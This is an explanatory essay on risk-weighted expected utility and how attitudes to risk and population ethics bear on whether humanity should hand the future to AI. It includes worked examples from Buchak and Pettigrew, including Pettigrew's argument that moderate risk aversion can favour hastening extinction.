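# Risk-weighted expected utility when human-led and AI-led futures can both go terribly wrong

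## What is being chosen, and how does risk-weighted expected utility score it?

Risk-weighted expected utility (REU) is a rule for choosing between options whose results are uncertain. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed it in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) as an alternative to expected utility (EU), the standard rule in economics and decision theory. Both rules consider how good each possible result would be and how probable it is, but REU lets someone who dislikes risk give the worst results more weight than their probability and the best results less. Philosophers have since extended the rule from private gambles to decisions about the long-run future. It is relevant to whether humanity should hand the future to AI, which people in the AI industry now debate openly.

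In a human-led future, humans keep the final say over the largest decisions. A handover transfers that final say to AI successors, whether or not humans survive. An empty future, one without sentient beings, is a third point of comparison because it separates futures worth having from those worse than nothing.

### The dispute over a handover

Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous utilitarian blogger, makes an unusually explicit case for a handover in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026). The blogger expects AIs to surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed of decision, and would give them most high-stakes decisions once they had proved coherent, well tested and free of hidden aims. Teslo, who opposes the whole idea, distinguishes a small group of supporters who would accept human extinction if something better followed from a larger group who want humans to live on under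 AI direction (*Handing over humanity*, 2026). Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports a handover (*Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, 2026). In November 2026, Mills reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic did too (*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied holding that view, and Castro reports his denial alongside a comment from OpenAI's Sam Altman, who called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026). In a poll described by Ortutay and Sanders, about 8 in 10 American adults called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control (*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).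 But opposing a handover does not by itself make a human-led future available. Mowshowitz knows of only one alternative that is not at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligent AI (*Being Against Handoverism*, 2026).

Attitudes to risk matter here because this choice may be made only once. A charity that places a thousand small, independent bets can expect the good and bad results to average out, so a cautious director and a bold one have reason to follow much the same policy. A single decision about who governs the future allows no such averaging. Bentham's Bulldog answers the worry that a handover is irreversible by arguing that human rule carries the same danger, since people have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. An early handover could also include a legal process by which humans might take power back. But a reader commenting on the essay *three thoughts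 on civilisational handoff* thinks that keeping human institutions in place is probably not enough, because they may atrophy. A handover therefore remains somewhat harder to reverse than continued human rule. Humans in charge can still hand over later, but after a handover they can regain control only if the AIs honour the agreement and the humans still know how to govern.

### Four kinds of future

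A human-led future and a handover to AI are both gambles over the same range of outcomes, each with its own probabilities. Four kinds of outcome are enough here. A great future is long and has very large positive value. A modest future also has positive value, but little compared with the best possible future. The empty future has utility zero, where utility is the number that represents how good an outcome is. A suffering-filled future has a total value far below zero. An s-risk, short for "suffering risk", is the risk of such a future.

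Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, assigns utilities to a similar set of four futures. The best is a population of 10 billion living with extraordinary pleasure for a billion years. That makes 10¹⁹ years of human life, worth 10¹⁹ units at one unit of utility per year. The worst has the same population and duration but lives of unremitting pain, and Pettigrew gives it −10¹⁹ on the assumption that pain can be as bad as the greatest pleasure is good. Between them is a broad middling category worth 10¹¹ units, as much as ten years of today's population living at the highest level of pleasure. Extinction within a century gets 10⁴ units rather than zero because people go on living mediocre lives until then. Those last hundred years are negligible next to the other figures, and the empty future as defined here leaves them out.

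Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run on a compromise among reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of a world run on the right values, and that an unguided world, the expected result of not handing over, would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise world. If the guess is anywhere near correct, a future that most people today would regard as a triumph could still be "modest" on this scale.

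The empty future is also different from human extinction. Pettigrew's basic model counts only human pleasure and pain, so in that model nothing of value or disvalue is left once humans die out. But if humans died out and left behind animals, or sentient machines whose lives went wonderfully or horribly, the future would not be empty. If the machines had no experiences, and no animals or other sentient beings remained, the future would count as empty however much the machines built.

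Setting zero utility at non-existence is partly a convention, because adding the same constant to the utility of every outcome adds that constant to the score of every option, under both EU and REU, and leaves the ranking of options unchanged. But whether a future is worse than there being nobody at all, and so has negative utility on this scale, is not a matter of convention.

### Expected utility and the birdwatcher

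Suppose an option has n possible outcomes, listed from worst to best, with utilities u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … ≤ uₙ and probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. To find its expected utility, multiply each utility by its probability and add the results:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

The rule is then to choose the option with the highest total. Pettigrew illustrates what this leaves out with the example of Sheila, a keen birdwatcher planning a birthday trip. Each new species she sees gives her the same amount of extra pleasure, so one species counts as one unit of utility. At Shapwick Heath she is sure to see 49 new species. At Leighton Moss she will see 100 if the migration has not started and none if it has, and she thinks the two are equally likely. The expected utility of Leighton Moss is ½ × 0 + ½ × 100 = 50, against 49 for Shapwick Heath, so by the standard rule she should go to Leighton Moss.

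Pettigrew thinks it is still quite rational for her to go to Shapwick Heath. She gives up one species on average but rules out a birthday with no new birds. Expected utility can't account for that reason, because it weights each outcome only by its probability and gives no extra weight to seeing no new birds for being the worst outcome.

### The risk function

REU accommodates this reason through a risk function, r, which turns the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome into a decision weight between 0 and 1. Certainty gets full weight, r(1) = 1, and impossibility gets none, r(0) = 0. In Pettigrew's version of the theory, r must also be continuous and strictly increasing, while *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2024) requires only that it never decrease. Under the looser condition, r(p) can be zero for every probability below 1, in which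 case an option's score is the utility of its worst possible outcome, however improbable.

Write Pᵢ for the probability of getting outcome i or something better. P₁ is then 1, since the worst outcome is the least one can get, and Pₙ is just the probability of the best. One way to write the rule keeps the shape of the EU formula and changes the weights:

REU = [r(P₁) − r(P₂)]u₁ + [r(P₂) − r(P₃)]u₂ + … + r(Pₙ)uₙ

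Each outcome's weight is the transformed probability of doing at least that well, minus the transformed probability of doing better. Economists call these weights rank-dependent because they depend on the outcome's rank as well as its probability. If r(p) = p for every p, the weight of outcome i is Pᵢ − Pᵢ₊₁ = pᵢ, and the formula reduces to expected utility.

Mogensen writes the same quantity as a climb from the bottom:

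REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

This version starts with the utility of the worst outcome, which is guaranteed, and adds the gain from each step up to a better outcome, multiplied by r of the probability of doing at least that well. It always gives the same score as the rank-dependent version. There, r(P₂) appears twice, multiplied by −u₁ and by u₂, and collecting those two terms gives r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁), the term for the first step up. The other terms combine in the same way. For most purposes this version is easier to reason with, because it shows that a risk-averse person takes the worst outcome as given and discounts the chances of doing better.

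The simplest family of risk functions raises the probability to a power k, so r(p) = pᵏ. At k = 1 a person is risk-neutral and follows expected utility. When k is above 1, r(p) is less than p for any probability between 0 and 1, so an even chance counts for less than a half and the person is risk-averse; a k below 1 makes the person risk-seeking. Sheila's score for Leighton Moss is now 0 + r(½) × 100. Her score for Shapwick Heath is 49 whatever her risk function, because a guaranteed result has no steps to discount. She should therefore choose Shapwick Heath if r(½) is less than 0.49, which for this family means any k above about 1.03.

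Such a small departure from risk neutrality is enough only because Pettigrew made the two reserves almost equal. With larger values of k, Sheila would give up much more to avoid risk. In place of an even chance of 100 species, she would accept as few as 35 or so guaranteed species at k = 1.5, and as few as 25 at k = 2. According to Mogensen, Buchak has suggested that a person may reasonably care five times as much about the bottom half of the possible results as about the top half, but not much more than that. That ratio gives r(½) = 1/6, or a k of roughly 2.6, at which Sheila would give up her even chance of 100 species for about 17 guaranteed ones.

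The economist John Quiggin weighted outcomes by rank before Buchak did, in a 1982 theory he called "anticipated utility". Buchak's version extends the idea to subjective probabilities, meaning a person's own degrees of confidence. This matters for choices about AI successors because there are no past frequencies to base probabilities on.

### The Allais choices

A defender of expected utility can answer the birdwatcher case by doubting that the hundredth species adds as much to Sheila's happiness as the first. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais published a case that no such adjustment to the utilities can explain away. It involves four gambles on a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, which Mogensen sets out as follows.

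| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

People tend to choose B, a certain $1 million, over A. They also tend to choose C over D, presumably because a 10 percent chance of $5 million looks better than an 11 percent chance of $1 million.

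No assignment of utilities to the three prizes makes both choices maximise expected utility, even if the extra millions are given little value. Tickets 1 to 89 pay the same under A as under B, so they cancel out under EU, and a preference for B must come from the last eleven tickets. That preference requires 0.11 × u($1 million) > 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u($0). Tickets 1 to 89 also cancel out between C and D, leaving the same two quantities to compare, but a preference for C requires the opposite inequality.

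Under REU, the shared tickets do not cancel, because they affect how the other prizes rank and the chance of doing at least that well. Let the prizes have utilities 0, 1 and 2, and let k = 2. Gamble B then scores 1. Gamble A has a 0.99 chance of at least $1 million and a 0.10 chance of $5 million, so it scores 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901. Gamble C scores 0.10² × 2 = 0.02 and D scores 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121. B therefore scores higher than A, and C higher than D, which is the common pattern. Ticket 100 matters more between A and B, where it is all that keeps A from guaranteeing at least $1 million, than between C and D, where it only moves the chance of winning from 10 percent to 11.

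How much this proves depends on how one describes the prizes. Mogensen notes a suggestion, which goes back to Howard Raiffa in 1968, that winning nothing after turning down a certain million may bring regret. If that regret is part of the outcome, the $0 in gamble A is worse than the $0 in gamble C, and expected utility (EU) can accommodate both choices. The Allais pattern therefore doesn't refute EU for someone who feels that regret, but it does challenge EU for anyone who would make the same choices without it, because they care about money and risk, and who sees no mistake in them. Whether such a person is fully rational remains in dispute.

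Buchak represents risk aversion with r, which acts on probabilities after the utilities have accounted for any decline in the value of additional money. Her risk aversion is therefore distinct from the fact that a second million dollars is worth less to its owner than the first. It also differs from ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown probabilities, which concerns what to do when one cannot settle on a single figure for p.

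### Scoring a gamble over futures

Applying REU to the future of a civilisation requires a further premise, held by utilitarians and other consequentialists, that the best outcomes are those containing the most good. Pettigrew points out that this premise specifies the ends of moral action but not the means, so it does not determine how someone who is uncertain which outcome will follow ought to choose. We can use REU to make that choice, with the total value of the future in place of Sheila's species count. Two people might then agree on the value of every possible future, and on its probability under AI successors and under human rule, and still disagree about a handover because one of them is more averse to risk.

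The table below works through one such gamble with invented numbers, taking k = 2.

| Future | Utility | Probability | Chance of at least this | r of that chance | Weight in REU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering-filled | −20 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Empty | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Modest | 15 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Great | 100 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The expected utility is −2 + 0 + 7.5 + 30 = 35.5, and most of it comes from the great future. The risk-weighted score starts at −20 and adds 0.81 × 20 for the step up to the empty future, 0.64 × 15 for the step to a modest one and 0.09 × 85 for the step to a great one, for a total of 13.45. Multiplying each utility by its weight in the last column and adding the results gives the same total.

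An option certain to produce the modest future scores 15 under either rule, which is far below this gamble's expected utility but slightly above its risk-weighted expected utility at k = 2. If the gamble stands for a handover and the certain option for continued human control, the choice has the same structure as Sheila's, and risk aversion favors keeping control. This similarity depends on treating human control as certain to produce the modest future. A human-led future has its own probability for each outcome, and its probability of being filled with suffering may be above zero.

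## Where do empty, suffering-filled and modest futures fall in the ranking?

With the risk function r(p) = p², the way an outcome's weight depends on its rank takes a simple form. The weight is the square of the chance of doing at least this well, minus the square of the chance of doing better. By the usual rule for a difference of two squares, an outcome of probability p therefore has

weight = p × (1 + chance of something better − chance of something worse)

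An outcome's weight equals its probability when better and worse outcomes are equally likely. An unlikely outcome gets almost twice its probability as its weight if it is the worst one, and almost no weight if it is the best.

### Two gambles over the future

The table uses invented numbers to compare two gambles. In the milder gamble, no outcome is worse than the empty future. In the harsher one, ten percentage points of probability move from the great future to a suffering-filled future, which is as bad as the great future is good.

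| Future | Utility | Probability, milder gamble | Weight, milder gamble | Probability, harsher gamble | Weight, harsher gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 100 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Modest | 10 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Empty | 0 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Suffering-filled | −100 | none | none | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The milder gamble has an expected utility of 62 and a risk-weighted score of 38.8. The great future is three times as likely as the empty one, yet both get a weight of 0.36. Because an empty future has utility zero, its large weight lowers the score only by leaving less weight for the great future.

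In the harsher gamble, expected utility falls by 20, to 42, while the risk-weighted score falls by more than 30, to 8.4. The suffering-filled future alone contributes −19 to the risk-weighted score. The empty future still has a probability of 0.20, but its weight drops from 0.36 to 0.32 because a better outcome is now less likely and a worse one is now possible. Its weight still exceeds its probability because better outcomes remain much more likely than worse ones.

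### Extinction as the worst outcome and as a middling one

Suppose human extinction would leave no other sentient beings, and so would produce the empty future. A project lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point and spreads that point over the other futures in proportion to their existing probabilities. In the milder gamble, the project adds about 0.78 to expected utility and 0.98 to the risk-weighted score. Risk aversion therefore strengthens the case for preventing extinction in this gamble, as most people would expect.

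In the harsher gamble, the same project adds about 0.53 to expected utility but only 0.46 to the risk-weighted score. An eighth of the probability moved away from extinction now goes to the suffering-filled future, where it counts nearly twice as much as it would under expected utility. Most of the rest goes to the great future, where it counts about the same as it would under expected utility. So a risk-averse person has less reason to fund the project than a risk-neutral person with the same probabilities and utilities.

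The size of the project matters too. Removing the whole 20 percent chance of extinction would add 11.0 to the risk-weighted score and 10.5 to expected utility, so a risk-averse person would again value it slightly more than a risk-neutral person would. Because p² gets steeper as p grows, each further point of probability for the great future adds more to the risk-weighted score than the last. So a risk-averse person can still favour preventing extinction when a suffering-filled future is possible, but risk aversion is no longer guaranteed to strengthen the case for it.

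### What Buchak says about preventing annihilation

Much of the literature assumes the milder picture. Buchak (2023) asks in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* how a donor's attitude to risk should affect a choice among three kinds of program. A "steady increase" program, such as distributing bed nets against malaria, does a small amount of good almost for certain. "Existential insurance" lowers the small chance of a massively bad event, and an "existential lottery ticket" raises the small chance of a massively good one, such as settling other galaxies. She gives the bad event a utility of −100, the neutral state 0 and the good event 100, and has each program add one unit of expected utility.

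All three programs deliver the same average benefit, so a risk-neutral donor is indifferent among them. A risk-avoidant donor, Buchak's term for someone with a convex risk function such as p², ranks the insurance first because it delivers its benefit when things are worst, followed by the steady increase and then the lottery ticket. Buchak leaves the starting probabilities open, but if each extreme event has a 5 percent chance and k = 2, the insurance adds 1.91 to the risk-weighted score, the steady increase adds 1.00 and the lottery ticket adds 0.11.

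Buchak allows one exception, when the steady program adds one unit in every state, including the bad one. An extremely risk-avoidant donor could then prefer the steady program, because it makes the bad event slightly less bad, while the insurance only makes that event less likely. The limiting case is maximin, the rule of judging each option only by its worst possible outcome. Buchak imagines a maximin donor reasoning, "If we might die in a nuclear war, at least we'll all be healthier!"

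Buchak also considers ambiguity aversion, which favours the steady program over both existential ones because nobody knows how much a campaign against nuclear weapons changes the odds. If the donor is averse to both risk and ambiguity, the insurance may rank above or below the steady program, depending on which aversion is stronger. Since real programs rarely have equal expected utility, Buchak uses these results to show which kind of program each attitude favours and doesn't say which one a donor should choose.

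The bad event in her example is nuclear war, and she refers to nuclear annihilation in her introduction. In the transcript of the 2019 lecture on which she based the article (Global Priorities Institute, 2019), the worst event is again nuclear war or an environmental catastrophe, this time valued at −200. Neither version includes a future of lasting misery ranked below annihilation. However, her argument supports insuring against whichever outcome is worst, which need not be annihilation, because she defines "bad" only as much worse than most of the other possibilities.

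In the harsher gamble, the worst outcome is the suffering-filled future. Moving one percentage point of probability from suffering to emptiness adds 1.81 to the risk-weighted score, while moving one point from emptiness to a great future adds 1.05. Expected utility treats the two moves as equally good. Because extinction now ranks between the worst and best outcomes, preventing it is partly protection against a bad outcome and partly a chance at a great one. A shift toward extinction can also be partly an improvement, because some of the probability comes from the suffering-filled future.

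Greaves and MacAskill make the same assumption as Buchak in places. They defend longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most when we choose what to do. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), they argue that risk aversion seems to strengthen their case rather than undermine it, since the projects they discuss reduce catastrophic risks. That is right for a project that makes a miserable future less likely, but it doesn't follow for one that only keeps humanity in existence. An earlier version of the paper gave near-future extinction as its example of a low-welfare outcome that risk aversion makes it more important to avoid. Later, when discussing maximin, that version described the worst outcomes as futures of mostly highly negative value, or at best of little or no positive value. If a highly negative future is possible at all, maximin directs all effort to preventing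 it and none to preventing extinction as such.

### How population ethics changes the order

Population ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. REU can assign weights only after these comparisons are settled, because it takes the ranking of outcomes as an input.

On the total view, the value of a future is the sum of everyone's welfare, so the modest future ranks above the empty one if it contains more happiness than suffering. Pettigrew points out that while people's lives have on average become much better in recent centuries, farm animals have become far more numerous and their lives much worse. A future that is modestly good for humans could therefore have a negative total if the sum includes animals.

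A critical-level view sets a higher bar. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, give its formula, in which each life contributes its welfare minus a constant c:

value = total welfare − c × number of lives

Adding someone to the world improves it only if that person's welfare is above c. One reason to choose a positive c is to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of excellent ones.

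Suppose the modest future contains ten lives, each with welfare 1, and the critical level c is 1.5. Its value is 10 on the total view but 10 × (1 − 1.5) = −5 on the critical-level view, which places it below the empty future. In the harsher gamble, switching to the critical-level view raises the modest future's weight from 0.24 to 0.32, lowers the empty future's weight to 0.24, and reduces the overall score from 8.4 to 4.4. The change of rank accounts for only 0.4 of that drop, because the modest future isn't very bad and moves down only one place. The lower utility accounts for the other 3.6.

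That calculation changes only the modest future's utility, but a critical level applies to every life. If the great and suffering-filled futures also contain ten lives each, their values become 85 and −115, and the gamble's REU is −2.2. A certain empty future, at zero, would then be preferable under REU, although the gamble's expected utility is still 30. If the modest future contained more than 230 lives at welfare 1 instead of ten, it would rank below the suffering-filled one, even though every life in the modest future is worth living. Critics call this kind of result the Strong Sadistic Conclusion, and Tarsney and Thomas consider such drawbacks arguably worse than the one a critical level was meant to avoid.

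Average utilitarianism values a world by the average welfare of everyone in it, so it can't assign a value to a world where nobody ever lives. It can still value an empty future, because people and animals have already lived. The modest future ranks above the empty one if its inhabitants would do better on average than everyone who came before them. Tarsney and Thomas show that, when the lives our choices don't affect are numerous enough, this view agrees with a critical-level view whose c is the average welfare of those lives. If most past animal lives were bad, c could be negative, and even some mildly miserable futures would rank above an empty one.

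Person-affecting views start from the idea that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. Greaves and MacAskill write that, on this approach, premature extinction is in itself "at worst neutral", because the people who would have lived never exist to lose anything. Anyone killed in the extinction may still lose a great deal. Many who find this approach attractive also accept the Asymmetry between creating good lives and creating bad ones. *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019) states it as a claim about what we ought to do. We should avoid creating bad lives, but we needn't create good ones. REU instead needs a claim about how good outcomes are. Knutsson quotes the philosopher Nils Holtug's version, that adding bad lives makes an outcome worse but adding good lives doesn't make it better.

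Taken at face value, this gives the great, modest and empty futures a value of zero as far as future people are concerned, so only the suffering-filled future counts. The harsher gamble then scores −10 under expected utility and −19 under REU. Risk aversion lowers the score, but a risk-neutral person with the same view of value would also prefer the empty future. Advocates may resist this result because, as Greaves and MacAskill observe, person-affecting theories usually don't specify how to handle risk.

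Suffering-focused views here are those that give suffering more weight than an equal amount of happiness. Suppose the modest future's total of 10 consists of 30 units of happiness and 20 of suffering. If suffering counts double, its value becomes 30 − 40 = −10. If the great future contains no suffering and the suffering-filled one no happiness, their values are 100 and −200, and the harsher gamble scores −16.2. Suffering now gets extra weight twice, once in the utilities and again because the outcomes that contain most of it rank low. Someone who gives extra weight both to suffering and to low-ranked outcomes should check that these are separate convictions.

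| View of value | Great | Modest | Suffering-filled | EU | REU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 10 | −100 | 42 | 8.4 |
| Critical level, modest future only | 100 | −5 | −100 | 39 | 4.4 |
| Critical level, all lives | 85 | −5 | −115 | 30 | −2.2 |
| Asymmetry | 0 | 0 | −100 | −10 | −19 |
| Suffering counts double | 100 | −10 | −200 | 28 | −16.2 |

All the figures are for the harsher gamble at k = 2, with the empty future at zero.

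Some views don't rank every pair of outcomes. "Narrow" person-affecting theories treat any two outcomes with different people in them as incomparable, which is why Greaves and MacAskill consider them implausible. Critical-range views, which replace the single level c with a range, also leave some pairs unranked. Incomplete orders pose a more basic problem for REU, because it weights each outcome by its place in the order and so can't weight an outcome that has no place.

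These disagreements are mostly about where the empty future ranks. Greaves and MacAskill note that when AI takes control, there may be a very large population whatever happens, so the comparison depends on how well those lives go. If two futures have populations of the same size, a critical level lowers the value of both by the same amount and can't change which is better. Population ethics therefore matters more when extinction is one of the options than when both futures are populated.

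### Very small probabilities

The probabilities in these gambles are large, but a suffering-filled future may be very unlikely. Under r(p) = pᵏ, a worst outcome of probability p has weight 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is approximately kp when p is tiny. A best outcome of tiny probability q has weight qᵏ, which is far smaller than q.

Suppose the best and worst outcomes each have one chance in a thousand and k = 2. The worst outcome's weight is just under 0.002, and the best outcome's is 0.000001. For the two to balance, the best outcome would have to be about 2,000 times as good as the worst is bad. At k = 2.6, close to the most risk-averse attitude Buchak considers reasonable, it would have to be roughly 160,000 times as good.

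Nearly all of this imbalance comes from discounting the best outcome. For any k above 1, the worst outcome's weight is never more than k times its probability, so a person with k = 2 at most doubles the weight of a remote catastrophe. There is no similar limit on how much the same person discounts a remote chance of the best outcome.

An unlikely outcome in the middle of the ranking gets a weight of roughly k × Pᵏ⁻¹ times its probability, where P is the chance of something better. If extinction has a 1 percent chance and a suffering-filled future, which is worse, has a 0.1 percent chance, P for extinction is 0.989. At k = 2, extinction's weight is then almost double its probability, about what it would be if nothing were worse. The balance between the two extremes that survival makes possible can still change the decision. If a great future has a 1 percent chance and a suffering-filled one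 a 0.01 percent chance, the great future is a hundred times as likely, but at k = 2 it gets only half as much weight.

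## How can risk aversion end up recommending extinction?

Pettigrew's argument, circulated as a working paper in 2022 and published in the philosophy journal *The Monist* in 2024, is based on the lopsided weighting of remote outcomes. He accepts the values of many longtermists and their optimism about the future, and replaces only their rule for choosing under uncertainty. He argues that a moderately risk-averse donor should then pay to make human extinction more likely.

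### Two charities and four futures

The longtermist case for preventing extinction owes much to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought that killing the last 1 percent would make a far greater difference than killing the other 99. *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (Pettigrew 2022), an earlier version of the paper, gives figures for this comparison. Suppose the survivors would rebuild within a thousand years, and humanity would then number 10 billion for the rest of a billion years. A war that killed 99 percent would mean the loss of just under 8,000 billion years of human life, and a war that killed everyone would mean the loss of over a million times as many. These figures count years of life but not their quality, which Pettigrew's main model takes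 into account.

Pettigrew imagines a donor who can keep a large sum of money, which leaves the status quo in place, or give it to one of two fictional charities. The Happy Future Fund would use it to reduce the risk of extinction and improve the prospects for later lives. The Quiet End Foundation would use it to work towards a peaceful, painless end to humanity.

A donation to the Happy Future Fund makes both a great future and a suffering-filled one more likely, since the fund may secure a long future that isn't happy. Its work could also backfire. Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* (2021), an early outline of the argument, gives the example of virologists who engineer more dangerous viruses to prepare for natural mutations. Such a virus might escape, or someone might use it to hold whole societies to ransom. Research on nuclear or AI safety could likewise give bad actors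 a blueprint.

For the status quo, Pettigrew puts the chance of extinction within a century at 1 in 100, of a great future at 1 in 100,000, and of a suffering-filled future at 1 in 10 million. He assigns the remaining 99 percent or so to the modest future because it can come about in many ways. He makes the great future a hundred times as likely as the suffering-filled one as a concession to longtermists, who often expect human well-being to keep rising.

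A donation to the Quiet End Foundation raises the probability of extinction by 10⁻⁵, and a donation to the Happy Future Fund lowers it by the same amount. The probabilities of the other three futures change in the opposite direction, in proportion to their existing values. (The paper's text gives the change as 10⁻⁴, but its formula uses 10⁻⁵, which is the figure that fits its results.)

### How the order reverses

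The table shows how a donation to the Happy Future Fund changes each future's probability and the two scores. A donation to the Quiet End Foundation has almost exactly the opposite effects.

| Future | Utility | Probability under the status quo | Change in probability | Effect on EU | Effect on REU, k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁵ | +1.01 × 10⁻¹⁰ | +1,010 million | +4.8 million |
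| Modest | 10¹¹ | about 0.99 | +10⁻⁵ | +1 million | +1.5 million |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 10⁻² | −10⁻⁵ | almost none | almost none |
| Suffering-filled | −10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | +1.01 × 10⁻¹² | −10 million | −15.2 million |
| Total | | 1 | 0 | +1,001 million | −8.9 million |

Under expected utility, donating to the Happy Future Fund is by far the best option. The donation adds about a billion units, each worth a year of life at the highest level of pleasure. Pettigrew compares this with saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness, which would add only about 7,000 years of life, at a lower level of well-being.

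At k = 1.5 the order reverses, with the Quiet End Foundation scoring highest, followed by the status quo and then the Happy Future Fund. Pettigrew considers this degree of risk aversion moderate. In the birdwatching example, it would lead Sheila to prefer 72 guaranteed species to an 80 percent chance of 100, and 4 guaranteed species to a 10 percent chance of 100. It is also well below about 2.6, the highest k Buchak considers reasonable.

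Most of the reversal comes from discounting the remote chance of a great future, which cuts that future's contribution from 1,010 million units to less than 5 million. The loss from the suffering-filled future grows only from 10 million to 15 million, and the donation would have lowered the score even if that loss had stayed at 10 million.

At k = 1.5, the status quo is worth about −1.1 trillion, compared with +99 trillion under expected utility. Extinction within a century is worth slightly more than zero. A donor with this attitude would therefore prefer certain extinction to humanity's present prospects, although Pettigrew asks only about a small change in the odds.

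### The switching point

Pettigrew gives results for particular values of k but doesn't derive the value at which the order changes. The derivation here uses only his numbers.

A donation to the Happy Future Fund raises the probability of every future except extinction by the same small fraction, about one part in 100,000. When a probability q rises by a small fraction, qᵏ rises by about k times that fraction. The great future's weight is qᵏ, so the donation adds k × fraction × qᵏ to it. The suffering-filled future has a weight of roughly k times its probability p, so the donation adds k × fraction × p. The factor k and the fraction appear in both terms, and in the term for the modest future, so they cancel. Three quantities are left to compare:

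- great future: 10¹⁹ × (10⁻⁵)ᵏ
- modest future: 10¹¹ × 0.99ᵏ
- suffering-filled future: 10¹⁹ × 10⁻⁷ = 10¹²

The great and modest futures count in favour of the Happy Future Fund, and the suffering-filled future counts against it. At k = 1, the great future contributes 10¹⁴, a hundred times the suffering-filled future's 10¹². At k = 1.5, the great future contributes only about 3 × 10¹¹. Even with the modest future's 10¹¹ added, the total is less than half of 10¹².

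The order switches where the two sides are equal:

10¹⁹⁻⁵ᵏ + 10¹¹ × 0.99ᵏ = 10¹²

Without the modest future, this would require 19 − 5k = 12, or k = 1.4. Including it raises the switching point slightly, to about 1.41. At that level, Sheila would trade an even chance of 100 species for about 38 guaranteed ones. Someone with k = 1.3, who would need 41 to make the same trade, is also risk-averse but should still support the Happy Future Fund.

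### Risk functions that differ only for remote chances

Pettigrew's calculations all use risk functions of the form pᵏ. At k = 1.5, a 1 in 100,000 chance of the best outcome gets a weight about 300 times smaller than its probability. A person's choices among ordinary gambles are weak evidence of whether they would discount such a remote chance so heavily.

Suppose instead that Sheila's risk function is r(p) = 0.4p + 0.6p², which is risk-averse and meets all of Pettigrew's conditions for a risk function. Sheila would trade an even chance of 100 species for 35 guaranteed ones, an 80 percent chance for about 70 and a 10 percent chance for about 5. These choices are close to hers at k = 1.5. But the great future's weight rises from about a third of 1 percent of its probability to 40 percent. With Pettigrew's utilities and probabilities, a donation to the Happy Future Fund then adds about 390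 million units to the risk-weighted score.

Two people can therefore agree about nearly every gamble they will ever face but still disagree about which charity to support. Pettigrew's result requires both a moderate dislike of risk and a near-total discount on very remote chances of very good outcomes. Some people may accept that discount, particularly if they are uneasy about letting tiny probabilities of enormous value dominate their decisions. But the discount needs its own defence, which the birdwatching example doesn't provide.

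### Changing the values

Pettigrew tests the argument by changing what counts as good, first by including animals, robots, AIs and simulated minds. If this multiplies every utility by the same factor, the ranking stays the same. If AIs exist in large numbers only in the long futures, the great future becomes better and the suffering-filled one worse, which widens the gap between the two donations. But the gap grows only in proportion to the added value, so the switching point hardly moves. Pettigrew also warns that people may keep giving too little weight to non-human suffering, and AIs could then live as badly as factory-farmed animals do now.

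A change that improves only the great future has more effect. Art, science and philosophy might have value beyond the pleasure people take in them, but their absence doesn't make a miserable world worse. Pettigrew finds that at k = 1.5 the Quiet End Foundation stays ahead until such "higher goods" multiply the great future's value by about 2.5. At k = 1.6 it is still ahead when they multiply it by 8. Solving the equation above gives slightly higher thresholds, about 2.9 and 9. At k = 2 the great future would have to be about 900 times as good. Higher goods might sway someone just past the switching point, but would probably not sway someone much more risk-averse.

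One might also hold that the existence of humans, or of intelligent beings generally, is good however they live. That would add value to both the suffering-filled future and the great one, and Pettigrew accepts that enough added value could restore the case for survival. But he doubts that existence has this unconditional value. He thinks human existence is valuable because humans can love one another and make valuable things, and in the suffering-filled future they never fulfil that potential. If human cruelty caused the misery, he thinks that future might be even worse than its pain alone would make it.

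He gives a similar answer to people who appeal to the widespread wish for humanity to continue, or to a debt owed to the past generations who worked and sacrificed for it. He thinks the people with that wish and those past generations wanted humanity to continue in a good way, and a future of universal misery would not give them that.

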